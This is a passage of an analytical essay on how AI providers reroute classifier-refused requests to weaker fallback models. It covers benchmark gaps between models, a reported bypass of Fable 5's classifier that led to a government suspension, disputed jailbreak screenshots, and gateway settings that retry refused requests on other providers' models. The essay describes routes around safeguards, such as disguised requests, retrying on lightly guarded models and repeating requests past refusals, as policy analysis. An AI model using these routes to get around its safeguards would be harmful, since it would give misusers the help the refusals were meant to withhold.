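In the fuller explanation that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. It said a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false positives. Anthropic said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal.

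Anthropic hasn't said why it kept a fallback here while removing the one for reasoning extraction. Its original reasons lead to different conclusions. If the main purpose were enforcing the ban on building competitors, a fallback would make little sense, because the ban covers the Opus models too. Yet Opus 5.5 sends these requests to Opus 5, which has no classifier for them, so *p* in the formula is close to 1, at least as far as this kind of safeguard is concerned.

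The fallback makes more sense if the purpose is to withhold the newest models' ability to speed up AI research. Opus 5 can then help with an ordinary training problem, including one the classifier flagged by mistake, provided its help falls short of what worries Anthropic. The company says it matches each model's safeguards to its capabilities, which fits this reading. Understanding AI wrote that Anthropic seemed mainly worried about rivals, especially in China. If so, the fallback is a fairly weak defence, since a rival with an account still gets whatever help Opus 5 can offer.

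With the November models, Anthropic also limited some of these abilities during training. It held back gains in areas such as improving language model architectures and optimising kernels, the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, the models perform about as well as Opus 5.5 in these areas. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the limit also applies to vetted customers. Because the limit was set in training, getting past a classifier would not restore the missing skill.

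## How much less the fallback model can do

The case for sending an exploit request to Opus 4.8 depends on Opus 4.8 being much worse at building exploits than Fable 5. The most detailed published comparison is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical report published at their launch. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and most of the report's figures for it come from Mythos 5, which shows what the model can do when no classifier stops it. Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at building exploits, slightly ahead at reproducing known software flaws, and a few points ahead on most biology tests.

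### Cybersecurity scores

Anthropic published scores for both models on four cybersecurity tests. The easiest to interpret is CyberGym, in which the model reads a general description of a known flaw in open-source software and tries to reproduce the flaw. The model gets one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks.

The model gets less help in the OSS-Fuzz test. It receives a fully patched program and a starting point for feeding it input, but no hint of where a flaw might be. It has to find a flaw and turn it into something an attacker could use. Anthropic ran this test on about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects.

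The other two tests mostly measure how well a model can build an attack after someone has found the flaw. In ExploitBench, the model gets a vulnerable version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, along with the patch that fixes it. Software then checks how many of 16 stages the model reaches, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. The benchmark covers 41 vulnerabilities, and the model has up to 300 turns on each. In the Firefox test, the model gets crashes that the older Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147 and has to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret file. Anthropic ran 250 trials, leaving out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so success is easier than in an attack on a real Firefox user.

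| Test | What the score measures | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known flaw reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Any memory-safety crash | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Ability to write to the program's memory, or better | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Average stages reached, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Firefox 147 | Complete working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 grows as the work gets closer to a usable attack. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at reproducing a flaw that somebody has described, but in the Firefox test Mythos 5 finished an exploit ten times as often. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 frequently gained partial control of the program but failed to turn it into full control. This is good evidence for the company's position, because an attacker generally needs the finished exploit. It also means no single number describes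 the capability gap in cybersecurity, since switching to Opus 4.8 reduces help with finding bugs much less than help with exploiting them.

ExploitBench also gives a rough idea of how much more a misuser could get from Opus 4.8 than from another company's model. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that was already public, averaged 4.44 stages, about one fewer than Opus 4.8. So at launch, somebody whose request fell back to Opus 4.8 probably got only a little more help than GPT-5.5 could have given them. The comparison may slightly understate GPT-5.5's ability, because Anthropic ran it in the benchmark's standard setup instead of OpenAI's own. Anthropic also ran these tests with safeguards off, and Opus 4.8 normally has some, so an ordinary user may get less from it than its score suggests.

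The UK AI Security Institute independently tested early versions of Mythos 5, and Anthropic published its conclusions. The model broke through a simulated company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts, the same as its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. On the institute's expert-level tasks, it did better than GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model the institute had tested. The institute warned that its simulated networks are small and have nobody defending them. Its conclusions support the claim that the underlying model is unusually capable, but they don't include a score for Opus 4.8, so the estimate of the gap between the two models depends on Anthropic's own measurements.

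### Fable 5 with its safeguards on

Anthropic's technical report gives no scores for Fable 5 itself on these cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 must perform almost identically to Opus 4.8 because the classifiers consistently fire on these tests and Opus 4.8 then takes over. It concluded that Fable 5 provides no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

That inference is reasonable for someone who openly asks Fable 5 to attack something. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but they took an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 had usually done a fair amount of work by the time Opus 4.8 would have taken over. Anthropic doesn't report how far Fable 5 had got, or how well Opus 4.8 does when it continues from there instead of starting from nothing. Opus 4.8 might do better by building on the stronger model's work than it would alone.

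The inference also doesn't extend to an attacker who disguises the request. If a disguised request gets past the classifiers, Fable 5 answers it and no fallback takes place, so the scores for Mythos 5 are the better guide to what the attacker can get. The launch post's chart, which showed Fable 5 making no progress with its fallback off, has the same limitation, because Anthropic didn't try to evade the safeguards in those tests.

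Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests ordinary coding work at the command line, shows more directly how the two models perform together. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Fable 5 scored 84.3% with its fallback on. In 20.9% of trials, a classifier stopped Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 took over. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 in the remaining trials, the ones that fell back must have scored about 18 points lower than Mythos 5 would have on the same tasks, well above the five-point difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 overall. Perhaps the classifiers tend to stop the tasks on which Opus 4.8 is weakest, or perhaps changing models partway through a task hurts performance. Some of the difference may also be chance, since there were only 445 trials.

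### Biology scores

The published gap in biology is much narrower. The table gives the results for which Anthropic reported exact figures for both models, but omits a few similar ones.

| Test | What the model had to do | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleCellBench | Analyse gene activity in individual cells | 59.3% | 58.2% |
| BioMysteryBench, solvable | Answer questions from raw data that human experts had managed to answer | 83.9% | 80.4% |
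| BioMysteryBench, difficult | Answer questions that human experts had not managed to answer | 46.1% | 40.0% |
| ProteinGym Hard | Rank mutations by their effect on a protein | 44.8% | 39.6% |
| Protocol troubleshooting | Find and fix errors in laboratory instructions | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| Structural biology | Work out what a molecule does from its structure | 87.2% | 79.0% |
| VCT | Answer virology questions that include images | 56% | 47% |
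| LABBench2, patents | Answer biology questions using patents found online | 79.8% | 68.8% |

Mythos 5 outscores Opus 4.8 on every row, but never by more than 11 points. On VCT, the average expert scored 22%, less than half of Opus 4.8's score. Someone who asks Fable 5 a virology question and gets an answer from Opus 4.8 still has a very capable assistant, at least where Opus 4.8's own bioweapons classifiers allow it to answer.

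The virus-shell test, which Anthropic used at launch to illustrate the danger of Mythos-class models, also separates Mythos 5 from Opus 4.8 less clearly than the launch post suggested. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6, including Opus 4.8, beat the specialised protein model used as the baseline. Mythos 5 stood out when the testers supplied public data about another type of the same virus. Opus 4.8 and several other models then did worse, apparently because the data misled them, while Mythos 5 did about as well as before. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement, which may well matter more in a long project than a few points on a test.

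Anthropic worries most about long projects, and it has published much less about how Opus 4.8 does on them. In one exercise, six biologists with PhDs each worked with an AI specialist and Mythos 5 for 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat every specialist team. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

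Anthropic considered this exercise its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might substitute for rare expertise in developing new weapons, although it decided that the model fell just short of that threshold. But none of the teams used Opus 4.8, so the exercise can't show how much of the benefit a user would lose by falling back to it. With only six teams, the result would be fragile anyway.

In its launch post, Anthropic reports one comparison on open-ended work. Its scientists read molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model had written them, and preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. That would be a much wider gap than the test scores suggest. But the judges worked for Anthropic, and a hypothesis that a scientist prefers may still be wrong.

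Anthropic gives no biology scores for Fable 5 with its fallback on. It says that Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 when the classifiers trigger, as it does in cybersecurity.

### The Amazon report

Within days of the launch, what weaker models could do had become central to a dispute over whether Fable 5 should be available at all. Researchers at Amazon had found the bypass that led to the model's suspension. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit.

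According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called US government officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to share its findings. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details.

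Early that evening, the government sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic objected publicly the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

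On 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it. Anthropic had still trained a new classifier, which it said blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

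If Anthropic's account is right, the episode supports the argument for rerouting, because Amazon's researchers got past the classifier on Fable 5 but received nothing they couldn't have got from Opus 4.8. The danger lies in what only the stronger model can do, so little harm comes from a bypass that reaches none of it, or from a fallback model that gives the same answer.

But this makes the new classifier look rather odd, because it sends requests that use Amazon's technique to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. For the examples in the report, the classifier may change little except which model answers. The best defence of it is that the technique might have achieved more on other code. Anthropic showed that weaker models could match what Fable 5 found for Amazon, but someone who used the same technique on harder targets might have got Fable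 5 to find flaws that those models would miss. The government had reason to worry about that too.

Two models that can both do a task may also differ greatly in how often they succeed. Opus 4.8 wrote a working Firefox exploit in 22 of 250 trials, while Mythos 5 did so in 221. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts each weaker model needed to reproduce Amazon's results or how much help it got. The difference in success rate may not matter for one simple flaw, but it could be most of the uplift for a misuser who wants to attack many targets.

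Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result. Its most capable models were off the market, and its main argument for bringing them back was the finding that weaker models could do the same work. It chose which models to compare and reported the outcome itself. I would not dismiss the finding for these reasons, especially since other companies could easily have contradicted it, but published test runs would make it much more convincing.

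Independent support is limited. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed disproportionate to the findings. Her comments support Anthropic's description of the work as routine, but Axios doesn't report that she tried the same requests on other models.

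The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. That judgement is about how hard the classifiers are to get past, and doesn't establish whether Opus 4.8 can do the same work as Fable 5.

Other officials said little about the technical question. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. While the controls were in force, the White House adviser David Sacks said he hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue", according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. A source familiar with the government's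 thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and dismissed the problem as isolated.

Amazon declined to discuss what it had told officials. Its decision to warn them deserves some weight because, as a major investor in Anthropic, it had a financial reason to keep quiet. The warning shows that Amazon was worried about the bypass, but not that it knew how weaker models would do on the same requests.

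### Who wrote the answers in the screenshots?

Fallback can make a reported jailbreak harder to judge, as in another dispute from June 2026. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got Fable 5 to give useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and posted screenshots as evidence. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. Under the company's standard, a true jailbreak had to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance.

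The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) took the opposite view of the model's safeguards, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

A screenshot of a conversation that began with Fable 5 may show an answer from Opus 4.8, because the conversation stays on the fallback model after a switch. Pliny also described using several AI agents together, which makes it harder to tell which model wrote each answer. The best evidence would be the API's record of each reply, which names the model that answered. No such record appears to be public for these screenshots, so it is unconfirmed whether Opus 4.8 wrote any of the answers.

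The significance of the screenshots depends on which model wrote the harmful text. If Fable 5 wrote it, its classifiers failed, and a more determined attacker might have obtained something that only a Mythos-class model can provide. If Opus 4.8 wrote it, the classifiers worked as Anthropic intended, and Pliny got what anyone could have got by choosing Opus 4.8 from the menu. In that case, Anthropic could fairly say that nobody had jailbroken Fable 5, but a critic could just as fairly reply that a person using Anthropic's product had asked for something harmful and received it.

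### Capability gain as a measure of severity

After the Amazon episode, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has five levels, from informational to critical, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Two of its four criteria concern what an attacker gains: how far the jailbreak takes them beyond existing tools, and how many kinds of attack it works for. The other two are how easy the technique is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find.

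Anthropic's first criterion, capability gain, takes priority over the rest. A jailbreak that scores zero on it is classed as informational and not scored further, even if the technique is public and works every time. A top score requires output at the level of a domain expert, or a significant acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.

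Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that produced the same finding today would provide no capability gain, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

When Anthropic announced the framework, it made clear that existing tools include weaker AI models. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the bypass would therefore score at or near zero. That result suits Anthropic, which had just lost access to its own market for more than two weeks over the finding. But the criterion follows from Anthropic's earlier definition of uplift, and a scale that ignored what attackers can already do would rate trivial findings as emergencies.

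The criterion works less well as a test of rerouting because it counts Opus 4.8 as an existing tool, so nothing Opus 4.8 writes could score above zero. The added-risk formula avoids this problem by leaving the fallback model out of the comparison.

Anthropic applies a similar comparison in the classifiers themselves. It wants them to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. It considers finding easier ones low-risk, but still blocks some of that work as a precaution. It's hard to see how a classifier could apply this rule precisely, because a request to check code for flaws looks much the same whether the code contains an obvious mistake or one that only Fable 5 would notice. The rule for exploits is easier to apply, since Anthropic aims to block them whether or not another model could write them.

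### When the fallback model improves

At launch, Anthropic described the fallback in its apps as the most recent Opus model, then Opus 4.8. Under that rule, each new Opus release would improve the answers people get after a refusal, even if nothing about the refusal changed.

Anthropic published its technical report on Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and by 7 August it was sending Fable 5's refused biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's reason was that Opus 5 is weaker than Fable 5 in biology, but it gave no scores in that announcement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as better than Opus 4.8 at scientific reasoning and not more capable overall than Fable 5. An overall comparison is weak evidence about virology, since a model can be weaker in general but close in one subject.

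On the June scores, a fallback model had to gain only nine points on the virology test to match Mythos 5, compared with almost 80 on the Firefox test. The switch to Opus 5 could therefore have closed much of the measured gap in biology even if Opus 5 is only modestly better than the previous fallback. If the protection comes mainly from Fable 5's lead on longer research projects, where Anthropic thinks it is further ahead, Anthropic would need to test Opus 5 on such projects to show that the protection remains.

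The same August update let Fable 5 answer many more harmless biology questions itself, and Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its testing. Opus 5 now receives fewer requests, but a larger share of them probably concern virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic still treats as dual-use. The fallback model has become more capable over the same period.

Anthropic has since stopped automatically using the newest Opus model as the fallback, and cybersecurity requests have stayed with Opus 4.8 throughout. Meanwhile, the primary model has improved. In its technical report on the 5.1 models, Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms even Opus 5 on almost all the reported cybersecurity tests, including ExploitBench and the Firefox test. So the gap between Fable 5.1 and its cybersecurity fallback is probably at least as wide as it was in June.

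A wider gap means the refusal withholds more, but it doesn't make the fallback model's answer safer. Someone whose exploit request falls back today gets roughly the help that Opus 4.8 offered in June. As other public models get better at this work, that help adds less to what an attacker could find elsewhere, so keeping the fallback fixed should gradually reduce its uplift. In biology, the uplift could have risen or fallen, depending on whether the move to Opus 5 improved the answers faster than other public sources improved.

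## When the second model has weaker safeguards

Anthropic measured how well Opus 4.8 writes exploits with its safeguards off, but a rerouted request reaches the model with them on. What a misuser gets therefore depends on both the fallback model's capability and the strength of its safeguards. A less capable model makes rerouting safer because its answers provide less uplift (*u* in the added-risk formula), while weaker safeguards make rerouting riskier because they raise *p*, the chance of getting an answer at all.

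### Four combinations

| Fallback model | Lightly guarded | Well guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Much less capable than the primary model | Answers most requests, but its help adds little | Refuses many requests and adds little when it answers |
| About as capable as the primary model | Supplies most of what the refusal withheld | Withholds the same help, for as long as its safeguards hold |

A fallback model is a full loophole only if it is both capable and lightly guarded. A lightly guarded model with modest abilities may look more dangerous in a screenshot than it is, because it agrees to almost anything but does it badly. The exception is content that a provider wants no model to supply, such as help with biological weapons, where even a mediocre answer does damage.

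A capable, well-guarded fallback model is harder to judge. If a program sent an exploit request from Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra, the likely result would be a second refusal, since OpenAI blocks such requests too. But that second refusal would be the only protection left, and its reliability depends on how much the two sets of safeguards differ. Suppose each company's classifier misses 5% of harmful requests. If both miss the same ones, the second will catch everything the first stops. If their mistakes are unrelated, 5% of the stopped requests will get through, and an attacker who has studied the second classifier could probably get more through.

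### How well Anthropic guards each model

When Anthropic reroutes a cybersecurity request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the request goes to a model whose safeguards are easier to get past. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic published a test in which an automated attacker tried to make a model complete a short task related to offensive cybersecurity. The attacker had 400 turns and could restart or rewind the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models.

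Anthropic warned that the tasks were mostly simple and unlike real use. Some only involved encrypting files on a remote server, which is a step in a ransomware attack but can also be routine system administration. Such tasks are probably hard for a classifier to recognise, and an attacker gains little from help with them, so the test may overstate how often attackers get anything useful. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the system it offers to customers.

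One of Anthropic's outside partners also found Fable 5 the most robust of the models it tested, ahead of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single-message requests for help planning an attack, developing an exploit or evading defences, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic did not give the matching figure for Opus 4.8, the figure that matters most for rerouting.

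Opus 4.8 still has substantial safeguards. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described two kinds of blocked activity as of July 2026. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have little or no defensive purpose, and Anthropic doesn't lift those blocks through its vetting programme. By default, Opus and Sonnet models also block high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools, but vetted defenders can apply to have that block adjusted.

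Anthropic sends exploit requests to a model that blocks exploitation by default, which is slightly puzzling. Probably many of these requests are refused a second time, and the classifiers on Opus 4.8 also let through many that the newer ones stop. Anthropic set the classifiers on Fable 5 to be unusually strict, and its help pages include instructions for users whose requests the fallback model also blocks. It doesn't appear to have published how often that happens, so nobody outside the company can estimate *p*.

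Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 and has stricter cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's technical report on the model, these safeguards match those on Fable 5, except that Opus 5 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic judges Opus 5 substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, puts it closer to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.8 on dangerous tasks. If he is right, releasing Opus 5 with the looser safeguards of Opus 4.8 would have given anyone access to a fairly capable, lightly guarded model.

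Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had no safeguards that block cybersecurity requests, at least as of June. That limits what the red-teaming comparison can show, because on Opus 4.6 the red-teaming program only had to overcome the model's own tendency to refuse, not a classifier. The vetting programme's coverage fits this account. Until October, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, it covered Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.7 and Sonnet 5, but not Opus 4.6, which would have had no block to lift.

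Anthropic's earlier advice is harder to defend than its current routing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, Anthropic suggested that developers automatically retry blocked requests on the older Sonnet 4, which "uses different safety measures" and might process them. Anthropic offered users of its apps the same option.

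These filters covered a narrow category of potentially catastrophic content, where it is least acceptable to rely on the second model being slightly less capable. Anthropic gave the advice because the filters could mistake harmless material, such as encoded text or the long identifiers that programmers use to label versions of their code, for an attempt to hide something. The company also matches safeguards to capability, so it had presumably judged Sonnet 4 unable to give serious help. But if a blocked request was a real weapons question, protection depended on the capability gap between two successive models and whatever lighter safeguards Sonnet 4 had.

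### The list of permitted fallback models

When Anthropic's servers handle the retry, they accept only certain fallback models for each primary model. Anthropic lists the current choices in its guide to fallback credit.

| Primary model | Permitted fallback models |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8, Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8, Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | None |

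The entry for Haiku 5.5 comes from *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. The page also lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5. Anthropic's longer list is probably the current one, since the company now sends Fable 5's biology refusals to Opus 5.

Opus 4.6 isn't in the table, so Anthropic's servers won't pass a request refused by one of these models to a model without blocking cybersecurity safeguards. They also won't pass it to a stronger model. But the list is the same for every category of refusal, so a developer can choose Opus 5 for cybersecurity refusals from Fable 5, although Anthropic's default is Opus 4.8. A request for an exploit would then face much the same safeguards as it did on Fable 5. A request to find flaws in source code would go through, and Opus 5 is better at finding them than Opus 4.8. Anthropic already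 offers that help to anyone who asks Opus 5 directly.

The list of permitted fallbacks limits the retries that Anthropic's servers make automatically, but Anthropic states no such limit for retries from a developer's own software, which can call any model the account can reach. For these retries, the list affects only the refund for rebuilding the prompt cache. If Anthropic rejects the refund token, the developer can drop it and retry at full price. Haiku 5.5 has no permitted fallback, yet Anthropic tells developers to retry its refusals from their own software.

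For most accounts, that means models Anthropic already offers to the public. Vetted organisations can also use capable models with fewer blocks. Under the rules Anthropic published in October 2026, this access covers security work on their own code, products and infrastructure. They need separate approval to use these models to serve customers, and Anthropic isn't yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves. A vetted company that made such a model the fallback for a public chatbot would break those rules.

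### Retrying with another company

Companies use gateways largely to keep their applications running. If one provider is offline or overloaded, the gateway passes the request to the next model on a list. It can also treat a refusal as a failure and pass the request on in the same way.

LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that companies can run themselves, has a setting for sending refused requests to another model. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes separate fallbacks for content-policy violations, requests that are too long and all other errors. It gives the example of switching from OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud to a model from Anthropic. Because providers report refusals in different ways, LiteLLM translates their content-policy errors into one common type. LiteLLM's *Restrict Model Access* defines content-policy fallbacks as models that can handle requests when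 the primary model rejects content for safety reasons.

When a gateway converts every refusal to a single type of error, it discards the refusal's category, which Anthropic's own system uses to choose a fallback. The gateway then sends every refused request to the same backup model, whether the classifier stopped a request for malware or misread a question about vaccines.

OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one account, retries refused requests by default. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, any error, including a moderation refusal, can trigger the next model on a developer's list. A developer who lists a backup model in case of an outage may therefore have set it up to receive refused requests too, without having thought about it.

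OpenRouter also accepts fallback instructions in Anthropic's format, but it routes requests itself instead of calling Anthropic's fallback feature. A developer could move a program to OpenRouter with almost no visible change to the code, and Anthropic's list of permitted fallback models would no longer limit where refused requests go.

Gateway software can also treat a refusal written by the model itself as a failed call, as LiteLLM's documentation shows. Anthropic's servers never do this. A gateway that retries such requests overrides the primary model's decision as well as the classifier's.

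How much harm it does to send a refused request to another model depends on the second company's safeguards. If they cover the same subject equally well, the user usually gets another refusal after a longer wait. The danger arises when one company guards a subject closely and another offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic checks its fallback models against its own safeguards. A developer using a gateway would have to compare the providers' safeguards, and providers publish little that would help.

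### Who is responsible for the second attempt

When one company refuses a request and another answers it, neither sees the whole exchange, so the retry looks like a first attempt to the second company.

Each company's terms deal mainly with its own service. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers and their users to follow its usage policy when they use its services, and to answer reasonable questions about compliance. Under OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, a user can lose access for "breaking or circumventing our rules and safeguards". Whether an automatic retry elsewhere counts as circumvention is debatable, since the user hasn't tricked OpenAI's classifier, which stopped the request as intended, and OpenAI's model hasn't produced the answer. If the request was for ransomware, the user has probably broken both companies' policies anyway. The hard cases are dual-use requests that one company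 blocks as a precaution and the other allows.

OpenRouter's *Terms of Service*, dated 31 August 2026, make customers solely responsible for selecting models, following each model's terms and any violations by their own users. OpenRouter may cut off access to a model if the company behind it asks. One clause forbids circumventing safeguards, but it concerns models that a provider has closed to certain countries or organisations, so it does not cover sending a refused request to a model open to everyone.

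Both attempts are visible only at the gateway. LiteLLM's logs record which model the application first requested and how many fallbacks followed. But the company running LiteLLM often set up the retry itself, so it has little reason to check those logs for misuse. OpenRouter is an independent intermediary and could in principle notice a pattern across many customers. By default, though, it doesn't store their inputs after sorting them into broad categories, which protects privacy but makes misuse harder to trace.

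The developer seems most responsible, because it picks the second model, knows what the application is for and can turn off the retry. The second provider is still responsible for what its model writes, since the model would have given the same answer to anyone who asked it directly. The first provider has the weakest connection to the result, although it can help the developer by stating clearly why its model refused.

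### Open-weight models

An open-weight model can be capable and have no safeguards. Its developer can't monitor or ban people who run their own copies, and those users can often undo its refusal training easily.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber capabilities by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well. An earlier, more general estimate from UK AISI, based on outside data, put the lag at 4 to 8 months.

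The July figure combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks covering skills such as reverse engineering and exploitation, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second kind was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the frontier when it came out.

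Safeguards did little to stop the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, mostly on reverse engineering, but the testers got past its refusals by repeating the request a few times. A full-length run on the simulated network was also affordable, at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such tests and its test networks have no defenders. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than estimated. The estimate also doesn't cover biology. Most importantly for Fable 5, the closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched all date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had ever recorded. The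 institute cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

A later test suggests that they had not done so quickly. UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cybersecurity but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. It helped with exploit development and attacks without refusing.

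### What a refusal achieves once a substitute exists

The benefit of a refusal can be short-lived. In February 2026, OpenAI began rerouting some cybersecurity traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. By June, anyone could download a model that did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on UK AISI's short tasks. For work of that kind, the refusal delayed a capable attacker by roughly four months. After that, it mattered much less whether OpenAI answered with GPT-5.2 or didn't answer.

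In the summer of 2026, Fable 5's refusals still withheld help that open-weight models couldn't match, because none that UK AISI had tested came near Mythos 5 at building exploits. But Opus 4.8's answers provide less uplift as open models approach its level. Open models had already caught up on some easier tasks. Kimi K2.7, an older Moonshot model, was among the models that reproduced the findings in the Amazon report.

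Even a short delay can be valuable. UK AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the strongest closed models may find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. This supports withholding the strongest model's abilities from the public while giving defenders access to them. It gives little reason to also withhold the fallback model's answer if an open-weight model would give the same one.

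Some security researchers think refusals cause little real delay. Tim Becker, whom PiunikaWeb (2026) cited in an article about blocks in Claude Code, argued that real attackers use models they host themselves. That is plausible for attackers who care about secrecy, since using a provider's model gives the provider a record of their work. But until open models catch up, those attackers have to use a less capable model, and limiting them in this way is much of the purpose of a refusal.

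Becker's point also doesn't cover people who would never set up their own model. A refusal from Fable 5 or GPT-5.3-Codex may well stop them, and sending their request to a guarded fallback model gives them fairly little. But if the application's developer has listed a strong open-weight model as the backup for refusals, these users get an unguarded model without having to find it, install it or even know it exists.

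## What the second model inherits from the first

The scores behind Anthropic's capability-gap argument come from tests in which Opus 4.8 worked alone. Many real fallbacks happen in the middle of a job, and Opus 4.8 then starts from whatever Fable 5 has already written. If Fable 5 has already done the harder part, the two models together may do better than Opus 4.8 did alone.

### The conversation so far

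Anthropic's apps re-run a stopped request in the same conversation, so the Opus model receives the user's earlier messages and Fable 5's earlier answers, including any plan, diagnosis or code they contain. In a coding job, it also has access to the files Fable 5 has already changed.

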